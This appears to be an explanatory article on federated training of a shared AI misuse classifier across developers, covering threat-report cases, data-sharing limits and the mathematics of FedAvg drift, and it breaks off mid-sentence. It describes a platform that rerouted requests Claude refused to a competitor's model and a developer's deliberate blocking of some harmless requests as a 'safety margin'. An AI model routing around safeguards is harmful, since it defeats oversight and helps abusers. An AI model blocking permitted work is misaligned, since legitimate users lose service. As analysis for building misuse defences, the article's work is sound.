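# Federated training of a shared misuse classifier across AI developers: partial participation, non-IID logs and differing labels

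## What a shared misuse classifier is, and why developers would train it without pooling logs

A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation is to serve a prohibited harmful purpose, such as fraud, a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Companies that offer AI models to the public run these classifiers alongside those models, and each company trains its own classifier on its own records. A shared misuse classifier would be a single model that several companies train together. Federated learning lets them do this without handing over their records. Each company trains a copy of the classifier on its own computers and sends out only the resulting parameter changes, which a coordinator combines.

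As of early December 2026, no group of rival AI developers is publicly known to be using a federated misuse classifier or to have announced one. Evidence on how one would behave therefore comes from federated learning theory, from its use in fields such as medicine, and from experiments on related tasks such as detecting abusive language.

### What the classifier does

A misuse classifier takes a prompt, a reply, or a conversation with all its earlier turns, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each category in a fixed label set, which might include fraud, cyberattack, biological weapons and benign. The developer chooses a decision threshold, the score above which it acts. It may block the reply before the user sees it, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or count the hit against the account and close the account after several. The classifier is trained on many past conversations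 from the developer's logs, both harmful and harmless, that people or another AI model have already labelled.

Anthropic, for example, has described training the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish four categories of use. The classifiers should block all prohibited use, such as ransomware and malware development. High-risk dual use is work that both criminals and hired security testers do, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic blocks this too, until it can better tell who is asking. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, often gets through, though Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of it. Benign use, such as debugging, should pass.

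The company blocks some harmless or nearly harmless requests out of caution. It calls this zone the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but also blocks more honest users. These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware or other technical element. So even within one company, a classifier has its own categories and limits, and another company has no particular reason to choose the same ones.

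### Why one developer sees only part of the abuse

A classifier learns from the misuse its developer has seen, but people who misuse AI models often use several. Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, show how traces of this misuse end up in different places.

One case is a fraud in which an app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, though AI personas did most of the talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million in total. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the studio had recruited to make the apps look authentic, and also moderated photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model produced the avatars. The instructions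 to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The image model's provider presumably saw only requests to edit portraits.

The other case began when Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request related to research that could make a virus more dangerous. The investigation led to a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. Its developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. When one developer blocks more strictly, more of the later attempts, and the training data they provide, end up in another developer's logs. That developer may have little experience recognising such attempts.

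The diverted biology requests are a fairly good argument for a shared classifier, since the competitor that received them would benefit from a model already trained on the refused ones. The dating apps are a weaker argument. Joint training gives each developer a detector trained on a wider range of examples, but it does not link accounts across companies, and a detector that reads single exchanges will find little when none of them looks wrong by itself. Anthropic dealt with the dating apps by investigating them and telling the other labs what it had found.

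Training on logs from more companies would not fix every weakness of a classifier. In two further cases, on venoms and toxins, Anthropic's biological classifier largely did not hinder the work. This was by design, because the same research can lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify what the user intends in such highly technical areas, and that access should depend on who the user is, which more companies' logs would not reveal.

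### Why the conversations stay where they are

Promises to customers already prevent developers from pooling many of their logs in one database to train a classifier on a wider range of examples. Many regulated businesses want an arrangement called zero data retention. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the developer's systems analyse prompts and responses under this arrangement and then discard them, so there are no logs to pool. Anthropic does retain the inputs and outputs of its free and paid consumer plans.

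In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the activity data needed for detecting misuse stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. The Stack noted a similar policy from OpenAI a month earlier. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported that the Anthropic system had reached public beta by late November and is meant to detect misuse spread across many requests. Like federated training, the system can work without moving the data, but it connects one developer with its own customers and involves no joint training among rivals.

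Data protection law is a second obstacle. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to pass personal data to another company, and it may not freely reuse data for a purpose unrelated to the one it collected them for. Misuse logs contain a lot of personal data, much of it about victims. In the dating-app conversations, some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Because of safety margins, the logs of blocked requests also include data about many people who did nothing wrong.

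Anthropic has objected to competitors passing it their users' conversations. It found that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to use the responses as training data, and it judged the practice "likely inconsistent with privacy laws". Sharing conversations for safety would be easier to justify than the labs' commercial use, but it would involve the same kinds of data, including names, email addresses and company data.

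Developers also have commercial reasons not to pool their logs. Conversations with a strong model can be used to train a rival through distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a single unauthorised distillation campaign by Alibaba. A company fighting off such campaigns is unlikely to give transcripts to its competitors voluntarily. Logs also show who a developer's customers are, how much they use the product, and which tricks get past its safeguards.

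Competition law also matters here, because authorities can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information between rivals as collusion, whatever the motive. A good purpose helps, but the companies still have to control what else they share along with the safety information.

### What developers exchange today

Developers do exchange information about misuse in more limited forms, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies that have piloted the exchange as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), threats such as known attackers and their methods, and "capabilities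 of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which includes improving systems that detect potential misuse, so a shared classifier would suit the agreement's purpose. But the agreement's scope is narrower than a general misuse classifier would need, and ordinary fraud does not fit easily under any of its three headings. The Forum also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It had to build legal and technical infrastructure to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law before the exchange could work.

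The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating how models handle dual-use prompts. The Forum planned to bring in other frontier AI companies.

Outside the Forum, companies publish threat reports with indicators such as internet domains, network addresses and the names of fraudulent apps. A common scale for the severity of jailbreaks is also in development. Anthropic's draft rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to how much they add to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone can turn them into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find them. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*,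 Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system. A broader exchange is still only a plan. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) described a proposal from more than 120 organisations to report AI security incidents confidentially and perhaps later publish detection rules.

All of this helps investigators, but it is not enough to train a classifier. A network address is useless once the fraudster has changed it. A severity rating helps a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but does not help it detect the next one. Jailbreak collections come closest to training data, but they contain only attacks. Training must also include the far more numerous harmless requests that resemble attacks, or the classifier will flag those too. These harmless requests are the data companies have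 the least right to share.

### How federated learning would work

In federated learning, each company helps train a shared model on its own conversations, both harmful and harmless, without sharing them. These companies are called clients. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes as follows.

1. The coordinator, perhaps an industry body or a contractor, sends the current model to the clients.
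2. Each developer runs the model over its own labelled logs and adjusts the parameters in a number of small steps, so that the scores fit its labels better.
3. Each developer sends back the adjusted parameters, or the difference from those it received. This is a very long list of numbers and contains no text.
4. The coordinator averages the lists, usually with more weight for developers with more data. The average is the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

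Federated averaging (FedAvg) is the standard version of this procedure. After enough rounds, each developer installs the finished model in its own systems and sets its own thresholds.

*Federated Learning* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, presents the method as a way to mitigate privacy risks, because the raw data remain at their source. The lists of numbers can reveal something about the logs behind them, so a developer that joins still takes some risk, though less than it would with a common database.

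Much of the research on federated learning is about a quite different setting, called cross-device. A typical example is a keyboard app that learns to predict the next word from what people type on millions of phones. Each phone holds little data and takes part rarely, perhaps when it is charging, and it may never take part again. The coordinator picks a small sample of phones for each round, and dropouts don't matter because thousands of similar phones can replace them.

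AI developers would be in the cross-silo setting, where a few organisations, perhaps five to ten, each have a large dataset and their own engineers. This is easier than training across phones in some respects, because developers can take part in every round, keep information between rounds, and sign a contract about how they label data and what they send. But losing one participant does more harm. If six developers count equally and one leaves, the group loses a sixth of the training signal and possibly most of its data on one kind of abuse. A developer would probably leave because of a lawsuit, a change of strategy or a disagreement about definitions, and these reasons may well be related to the kind of data it holds, unlike the low battery that makes a phone drop out.

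Medicine is an established example of cross-silo federated training. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) considers patient records that are scattered across many health systems and hard to bring together. Joint training on these records can make a model more accurate and more widely valid, but it adds operational complexity and some privacy risk, and may cause unexpected imbalances in accuracy. AI developers could face the same imbalances, since a shared model can improve on average while getting worse for one participant. The comparison is limited because people who misuse AI, unlike patients, may rephrase their requests to avoid detection or switch to another developer after being caught.

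### Four ways in which logs differ

Much of machine learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every example is drawn separately from the same source. Logs from different developers are non-IID, and they differ in several ways that affect training differently.

Some notation makes the kinds easier to separate. Let x be a conversation and y its label, and let developer i hold nᵢ labelled conversations from a distribution Pᵢ(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of conversation and label. One can split this distribution in two ways:

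Pᵢ(x, y) = Pᵢ(x) · Pᵢ(y | x) = Pᵢ(y) · Pᵢ(x | y)

Here Pᵢ(x) describes what the traffic looks like, Pᵢ(y) how common each category is, Pᵢ(y | x) how likely a label is for a given conversation, and Pᵢ(x | y) what the conversations within one category look like.

The simplest difference between developers is how much labelled data each has, nᵢ. A developer with a popular consumer chatbot may have millions of labelled conversations, while one that sells mostly to banks under zero data retention may have a few thousand. If the coordinator weights each developer by nᵢ, the shared model will mostly reflect the consumer chatbot's conversations.

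Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, Pᵢ(x), differs between developers, while the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose one developer serves programmers and another serves the general public in forty languages. Both get requests for help stealing passwords, but users ask the first for the code of a fake login page and the second for a convincing phishing email in Portuguese. Reviewers at both companies would label all these requests the same way, but each company has examples of only one type.

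Label shift means that the classes occur in different proportions, Pᵢ(y), across developers, while each class looks the same everywhere. Romance fraud might make up one in 500 logged conversations at a developer whose model is popular for companion apps, and one in 50,000 at a developer of coding tools, with much the same wording at both. Developers can also cause label shift themselves, as with the diverted biology requests, where one company's refusals raise the proportion of dangerous requests at another.

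Under concept shift, Pᵢ(y | x) differs between developers because they mean different things by the label. For example, suppose a user asks for help breaking into a test server and gives no proof of permission. One developer labels the request a cyberattack, while another, which caters to security professionals, labels it benign. Concept shift is easy to confuse with label shift, which also changes how likely an ambiguous message is to be misuse. But if reviewers from both companies knew all the facts of the case, they would agree on the label under label shift and still disagree under concept shift.

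Concept shift can remain even when developers use the same written rule. For example, Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow it to find the rest. Two developers could adopt this rule and still label the same request differently because one has a stronger model. The correct label can also change when a competitor releases a model that finds the flaw.

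Real logs will show all four differences at once, but the differences call for different remedies. Adding data from more developers helps with covariate shift, because each developer's logs fill gaps in the others', but it does not help with concept shift, because the added examples contradict one another.

### Three senses of "stable"

Whether a shared classifier can cope with such differences depends on what one expects of it. "Stable" can mean that training converges, so that the shared model changes less and less from round to round. If training doesn't converge, the model might swing back and forth, for instance because a different group of developers takes part in each round and pulls the model towards its own logs. The coordinator can check for convergence fairly directly, from the size of the changes and the errors on a fixed set of test conversations.

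It can also mean that the result does not depend on who took part. To check this, the coordinator would train the model once with all developers and once without one of them, then compare the two versions' scores on the same conversations. Both training runs may converge, but to different models. If the missing developer held most of the examples of romance fraud, the version trained without that developer may be noticeably worse at detecting romance fraud for everybody.

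In the sense users would notice, a shared classifier is stable if each developer's decisions do not shift between releases. To test this, a developer can run the old and new versions on a fixed collection of conversations, using its own threshold, and count how many decisions change. If the threshold is 0.80 and an update moves a conversation's score from 0.79 to 0.81, a request that went through last week is now blocked. At ten million conversations a day, a change in one decision per thousand means 10,000 different outcomes, and overall accuracy may look the same if the new errors roughly balance the old ones. A developer can limit these changes to some extent by adjusting its threshold or staying on the old version for a while, so its decisions may hold steady even when the shared model does not.

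Some shifts are welcome. In the biology case, the platform's operator regained access within days of the ban, and a classifier that never changed would soon be out of date. A developer would want to avoid changes in its own decisions that happen only because a competitor joined, left or relabelled its logs, without any new misuse or new rule of the developer's own.

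## How averaging behaves when developers' logs differ

If all the developers' logs were similar, averaging separately trained models would work almost as well as training one model on pooled data. When the logs differ, the shared model can converge to a worse solution than the best model for the combined data, even if the training curves look normal. The size of this gap depends largely on how long each developer trains between averages. We assume for now that every developer takes part in every round, because absences cause separate problems.

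### The algorithm

Federated averaging tries to minimise a weighted sum of the developers' losses:

F(w) = Σ pₖFₖ(w)

Here w is the classifier's parameters, and Fₖ(w) is the average loss on developer k's labelled conversations, which grows as the classifier's scores fit the labels worse. The weights pₖ add up to 1. Usually pₖ is developer k's share of all the labelled conversations, in which case F equals the average loss on the pooled logs.

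In each round, every developer starts from the shared w and takes E local steps of the form

wₖ ← wₖ − η∇Fₖ(wₖ)

The gradient ∇Fₖ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and the step size η sets how far the developer moves the model's weights in the opposite direction. In practice, the developer estimates the gradient from a small batch of conversations. After E steps, the coordinator replaces the shared model with the weighted average of the developers' models, w ← Σ pₖwₖ.

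With E = 1 and exact gradients, this is ordinary gradient descent on F, because averaging the developers' single steps is the same as taking one step along the average gradient. Larger values of E save communication, but from the second step on, each developer computes its gradient at its own copy of the model, which has already moved towards what suits its own logs. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that this movement, called client drift, slows FedAvg down even when every client takes part and computes exact gradients, so full participation and larger batches do not remove it.

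### Two developers and one parameter

Suppose the classifier has a single parameter w, the weight it gives to a request to continue a conversation on another app. In a coding-tool developer's logs such requests are harmless, and the best value is 0. In a chat-app developer's logs they usually point to fraud, and the best value is 1. The losses are quadratic:

- coding developer: F₁(w) = ½w²
- chat developer: F₂(w) = 2(w − 1)²

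The curvatures (second derivatives) are 1 and 4, so the chat developer's loss rises more steeply, perhaps because these requests appear more often in its logs. With equal weights, F(w) = ¼w² + (w − 1)². Its slope, ½w + 2(w − 1), is zero at w = 0.80, the value that training on pooled logs would find.

If a round starts at exactly 0.80, the best value for the shared model, with ten local steps and η = 0.1, the two copies first move 0.08 in opposite directions, and these moves cancel. Later moves don't cancel, because the chat developer's copy has only 0.20 to go and the coding developer's copy has much further. After ten steps, the chat developer's copy is almost at 1.00 and the coding developer's copy is at 0.28. Their average is 0.64, which is worse than the starting value.

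To find where FedAvg comes to rest, write mₖ for developer k's own optimum and aₖ for its curvature. Each local step multiplies the distance to mₖ by 1 − ηaₖ, so after E steps

wₖ = mₖ + (1 − ηaₖ)^E · (w − mₖ)

The shared model stops moving when the average of the wₖ equals the w from which the round began. Setting w = Σ pₖwₖ and solving for w gives

w = Σ pₖqₖmₖ / Σ pₖqₖ, with qₖ = 1 − (1 − ηaₖ)^E

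This is a weighted mean of the developers' optima. The extra weight qₖ is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that developer k covers in one round. With E = 1, the two values of qₖ are 0.1 and 0.4, which are proportional to the curvatures, and the mean is the true optimum, 0.80. With E = 10, they are 0.65 and 0.99, and the mean is about 0.60. As E grows, both values of qₖ approach 1, so the curvatures stop affecting the result and FedAvg approaches the plain average of the two optima, 0.50.

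| Local steps per round (E) | Where FedAvg settles | Distance to that point left after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.50 | under 1% |

Training converges fastest in the bottom rows, but to the wrong value, so a coordinator that checked only how much the model changes from round to round would prefer those rows. The value training converges to also depends on E, a setting that has nothing to do with misuse. If the coordinator raises E from 1 to 10 between two releases, w moves from 0.80 to 0.60, and some decisions change even though no developer's logs have changed.

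Unequal numbers of local steps have a similar effect. If the coding developer takes ten steps per round and the chat developer takes one, with their weights still equal, the model settles at 0.38. This can happen by accident when each developer makes a full pass over its logs and one developer has far more data. A contract between developers should therefore fix the number of local steps as well as the weights.

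### What the convergence theorems cover

Under certain conditions FedAvg does reach the optimum of F, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved. Let T be the total number of local steps each client takes, which makes T/E rounds. With full participation, their Theorem 1 limits the expected excess loss:

F(w_T) − F* ≤ κ/(γ + T − 1) · (2B/μ + (μγ/2) · ‖w₁ − w*‖²)

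B = Σ pₖ²σₖ² + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G²

F* is the minimum of F, reached at w*, and w₁ is the starting point. L and μ are upper and lower bounds on the curvature of the losses, κ is L/μ, and γ is the larger of 8κ and E. σₖ² accounts for the noise from small batches, and G² is an upper bound on the expected squared size of the gradients. Nothing inside the large bracket depends on T, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

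Γ measures how much the developers' data differ:

Γ = F* − Σ pₖFₖ*

Here Fₖ* is the lowest loss developer k could reach on its own logs with its own model. Γ is therefore the average increase in loss when developers share one model instead of each training their own. In the two-developer example, each developer could reach zero loss alone, but the best shared model has a loss of 0.20, so Γ = 0.20. A model large enough to fit everyone's training data would bring Γ close to zero, unless developers give the same prompt contradictory labels.

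The last term of B comes from drift and is proportional to (E − 1)², which is 0 for one local step, 81 for ten and 9,801 for a hundred. But very small values of E are wasteful because they require more communication rounds. Li and colleagues found in experiments on unbalanced data that the number of rounds needed first fell and then rose as E increased. They also showed that the guarantee holds only if E grows no faster than the square root of T.

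Theorem 1 requires a step size that keeps shrinking during training, and Theorem 4 shows that FedAvg does need this. For the proof, Li and colleagues constructed a ridge regression problem (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters). On this problem, FedAvg with any fixed step size and more than one local step settles at a distance from the optimum of at least order (E − 1)η, even with exact gradients, and more rounds do not bring it closer. In the two-developer example, the gap is roughly 0.24 × (E − 1)η when the steps are small. With ten local steps, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the resting point from 0.60 to 0.78 but slows progress.

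This schedule suits a misuse classifier poorly because its training never really ends. Each time the classifier has to learn a new kind of attack, the developers must raise the step size again, which brings back the drift.

The theorems also assume that the losses are smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, so developers could satisfy them by freezing the encoder, the layers that turn text into numbers, and training only a penalised linear head. If they also train the encoder, strong convexity fails, because a neural network's loss has many low points and its curvature can be zero or negative. The ceiling on gradients is a weaker assumption than it looks for a neural network, but a stronger one for a strongly convex loss. The gradient of such a loss grows without limit, so the ceiling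 can hold only while training stays within a bounded region.

*On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such networks, without assuming convexity or making the common assumption that the clients' gradients differ only by a limited amount. It measures heterogeneity with the equal-weight version of Γ. With suitably shrinking steps, the gradient of F still goes to zero, so training reaches a stationary point, where F is locally flat. This point need not be the best one, and even though training converges, a repeated run from a different start may give a different classifier.

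### Correcting the drift

FedProx, the simpler of two well-known remedies, discourages each client from moving far from the shared model. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, had client k minimise its loss plus a proximal penalty:

Fₖ(w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

where wₜ is the shared model at the start of the round. Setting λ = 0 gives back FedAvg. FedProx needs no additional communication and no memory between rounds, only a value for λ.

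The penalty reduces the error without removing it. If both developers in the example minimise their penalised losses exactly, qₖ becomes aₖ/(aₖ + λ). The model then settles at 0.62 for λ = 1 and at 0.76 for λ = 10. It approaches 0.80 only as λ grows without limit, and by then each developer's training barely changes the model. The model covers 99% of the distance to its final value in 5 rounds with λ = 1 and in 23 rounds with λ = 10.

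Li, Sahu and colleagues reported that FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in highly heterogeneous settings. The gain is not all due to FedProx's penalty on local models that move far from the shared model, because FedProx also keeps unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg discards. A small group of AI developers with their own data centres would have few slow devices, so keeping unfinished work would help them less.

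SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Developer k stores an estimate cₖ of its own gradient, the coordinator stores the average c of these estimates, and a local step becomes

wₖ ← wₖ − η(∇Fₖ(wₖ) − cₖ + c)

The estimates are called control variates. At w = 0.80, the coding developer's gradient is 0.8, the chat developer's is −0.8, and their average is zero. Subtracting cₖ and adding c gives both developers a corrected gradient of zero. Both copies therefore stay at 0.80, however many local steps each developer runs. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) also describes the ideal control variate as one that cancels each client's gradient at the shared optimum.

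The method requires the server and clients to send each other a second list of numbers, as long as the model, every round. Each client must also keep an estimate between rounds. Phones that may never return for another round can't do this well, but five or ten companies could.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round. In one version, they sorted the data by label, so each client held few kinds of character. In another, each client got 10% of its data from a common random mix. The table gives the number of rounds a logistic regression model needed to reach 50% accuracy.

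| Passes over local data per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% mixed | SCAFFOLD, 10% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

FedProx needed more than 1,000 rounds in every sorted case, though with a fixed penalty that Karimireddy and colleagues did not tune. SCAFFOLD clearly beat FedAvg on the sorted data, but mixing in a little common data helped FedAvg more than SCAFFOLD's correction did. This suggests supplementing each developer's training data with examples that developers are all allowed to hold, such as invented prompts covering every category. Real misuse logs would differ from invented prompts, so the benefit would probably be smaller than in the table.

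Later comparisons are less favourable to both corrections. *Federated Learning with Sample-level Client Drift Mitigation* (2025) reports accuracies for image classifiers trained on label-sorted data. In the mildest of these splits, SCAFFOLD reached 82.5% on pictures of clothing, against 73.6% for FedAvg and 72.6% for FedProx. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FedAvg led with 36.2%, and both corrections stayed below 32%. A correction can be exact for two quadratics but only an estimate in a neural network, and it may be out of date by the time a client uses it.

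### Starting from a pretrained language model

Most of these experiments trained small models from scratch, whereas developers would almost certainly start from a pretrained language model. Pretraining seems to reduce drift. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) compared the models of ten clients with very different image data and found them noticeably more alike with pretraining.

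Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, averaged only once, after all the local training. For language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, this worked about as well as averaging three times with the same total number of local steps. In their hardest split, ten clients held exam questions and ten others held general instructions. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model then scored 47.4% on an exam benchmark after one round and 46.8% after three. But it had scored 46.2% before fine-tuning, so there was little improvement for drift to reduce. On a chat test that GPT-4 graded, the model's score rose from 2.69 before fine-tuning to 3.26 with one round and 2.86 with three.

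Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes a large model's parameters very little and that its loss is smooth. This agrees with the two-developer formula, where qₖ is nearly proportional to the curvature and FedAvg settles close to 0.80 as long as E·η·aₖ is small. A misuse classifier may benefit less, because its head starts untrained on the categories and has to change a lot.

When drift is this small, correcting for it makes little difference. In *FlowerTune*, Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four ways of combining updates. On classifying the sentiment of financial texts, the task closest to misuse detection, FedAvg reached 66.1% and FedProx 66.8%. However, they split each dataset into similar-sized shards and left more heterogeneous data to future work, so these results are weak evidence about rivals with different customers. *An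 Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used heterogeneous clients to train a pretrained robot-control model, which succeeded in 97.5% of trials with FedAvg and 94.25% with FedProx.

The choice of optimiser can matter more. Language-model training commonly uses Adam, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so large and small gradients produce steps of similar length. *Correcting Before Adapting* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three clients whose optima are 0, 1 and 5. Their average loss is lowest at 2, but when each client runs its own Adam with the usual settings and no gradient noise, the shared model stops at 1, the median. Above 1, two clients pull the model down and one pulls it up, and the third client's greater distance from its optimum no longer gives it more influence. A developer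 with unusual logs could be outvoted like this even with a single local step per round.

Adding a SCAFFOLD-style correction after Adam has computed its step leaves the model at 1, while correcting the gradients before they enter Adam brings it to 2. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on four text-classification tasks. They divided the labels among 100 clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to create uneven splits. A lower parameter makes the split more skewed, and they used 0.1, which leaves most clients with few of the labels.

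| Average rounds to the target accuracy | FedAvg with momentum | SCAFFOLD with momentum | Adam, uncorrected | Adam, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a newsgroup post | 246 | 214 | 157 | 143 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 171 | 163 | 117 | 56 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 317 | 299 | 213 | 63 |
| Sentiment | 151 | 130 | 47 | 30 |

The correction doubled the traffic per round, so it reduced total traffic only on the two tasks where it more than halved the number of rounds. On newsgroup topics, which, like misuse detection, have many categories, it reduced the number of rounds by about 9%. A few data centres can handle the traffic, and the stronger reason to use the correction is that it removes the pull towards the median.

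Developers would probably train adapters to avoid sending billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. FedAvg averages B and A separately, and multiplying those averages generally doesn't give the average of the developers' updates. For example, if one developer's factors are 2 and 2 and another's are 0 and 0, their updates are 4 and 0, which average 2, but multiplying the averaged factors gives 1.

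In *CFLoRA*, Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that this error grows with the differences between clients' data and can also grow with the number of local steps, the same two factors that cause drift. Among earlier remedies, freezing one matrix limits what the adapter can learn, and stacking all the clients' adapters makes the combined adapter as large as all of them together. CFLoRA pairs each column of B with a row of A and trains only one member of each pair in any round, which makes the average exact and halves the number of parameters trained per round.

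Whether the error matters in practice depends on the skew. In *FedLoVA* (2026), with three clients and a moderate Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, plain averaging of both matrices was among the second-best methods. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) set the parameter to an extreme 0.01 and gave clients adapters of different sizes. Two ways of combining those adapters differed by 54 points on one language test, while another pair differed by less than half a point on a sentiment test. Even exact averaging would not remove client drift. *Rethinking Factor Sharing in Federated LoRA* (2026) derives an error bound for a method that shares only one of the two matrices. Part of that bound remains however long training lasts, partly because clients take multiple local steps.

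### How averaging dilutes a rare category

Suppose six developers of equal size train together, and only one has examples of romance fraud, which appear in one of every 500 of its conversations. In the combined data, they appear in one of every 3,000. The loss on these examples therefore has a sixth of the weight it would have in that developer's own training, the same as if the logs were pooled.

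Drift makes the dilution worse. Let w be the classifier's weight on wording typical of romance fraud. For the developer with the fraud examples, the loss is lowest at w = 1, with curvature 1. The other five developers occasionally see the wording in harmless companion chats, so their losses are lowest at w = 0, with curvature of only 0.1. F is lowest at w = 1/(1 + 5 × 0.1), or about 0.67.

In the first round, starting from 0 with ten local steps and η = 0.1, the holder's copy reaches 0.65. The other five stay at 0, so the average is 0.11. Over many rounds the shared model settles at 0.58 instead of 0.67. With 100 local steps it settles at only 0.24, because the holder's copy gets close to its optimum early in each round and then barely moves, while the other five, which move more slowly, keep moving back toward 0.

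LoRA weakens the holder's update further. When only the holder changes its adapter, the part of the update that comes from both matrices changing together is multiplied by the square of the holder's weight, so here it shrinks to one thirty-sixth instead of one sixth.

FedRS and FedLC address missing categories directly by adjusting the training loss so that clients do less damage to the scores of categories they rarely or never see. In the image-classifier comparison in *Federated Learning with Sample-level Client Drift Mitigation*, both beat FedAvg on label-sorted data with a hundred classes, though all the accuracies were below 10%. In the ten-class tests, both did worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10, but on the pictures of clothing FedLC did better and FedRS did slightly to clearly worse.

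An exact drift correction would bring the romance-fraud weight back only to 0.67, not to 1, because 0.67 is the optimum of the objective that the six developers agreed on. The coding developer from the earlier example is in a similar position. At the shared optimum of 0.80, its loss is 0.32, against 0.08 for the chat developer, and the coding developer could reach zero by training alone. No drift correction changes these numbers. Where two developers give the same prompt opposite labels, no choice of w will satisfy both.

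The developers can change the objective instead. Counting the holder's loss five times would raise the optimum for romance-fraud wording from 0.67 to 0.91. The new value would apply to all six developers, so the other five would probably flag more harmless companion chats.

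## What happens when some developers are absent

With only five or ten developers, some rounds will have to go ahead without one of them. If absences are random, training gets noisier but still converges toward the optimum the group agreed on. If some developers miss more rounds than others, training converges toward a different optimum, and the model gradually loses what it learned from a developer that stays away.

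### Random absence

Li and colleagues extended their convergence theorem to rounds in which the coordinator draws K of the N developers at random, all equally likely, and averages only their models. The bound on the excess loss keeps its form, but B grows by a sampling term:

(N − K)/(N − 1) · 4E²G²/K

The term for absent developers is zero when all developers take part. With five developers, it is 0.25E²G² if four are present and 1.5E²G² if two are, where E is the number of local steps and G² is the ceiling on the squared gradients. At ten local steps these come to 25G² and 150G², while the drift term in the same bound is 648G². Li and colleagues conclude that the convergence rate depends only weakly on K, the number of developers present. The whole bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so random absence slows training but does not change the solution it converges to.

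This guarantee requires equal weights for all developers, strongly convex losses and a shrinking step size. Step size matters even more when developers are absent than when all take part. In the earlier two-developer example, with ten local steps and η = 0.1, the model settled at 0.60. One round without the chat developer moves it to 0.21, and one round without the coding developer moves it to 1.00. With η = 0.01, the same absences move it from 0.78 to only 0.71 or 0.85. A coordinator should therefore not release a model straight after a poorly attended round. It could wait for a round with every developer present or release an average of the models from several rounds.

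In their November 2026 analysis of partial participation, which covers neural networks, Wang and colleagues did without bounded gradient dissimilarity. This common assumption requires constants ζ and ψ such that, for every w,

(1/N) Σ ‖∇Fₖ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ ζ² + ψ²‖∇F(w)‖²

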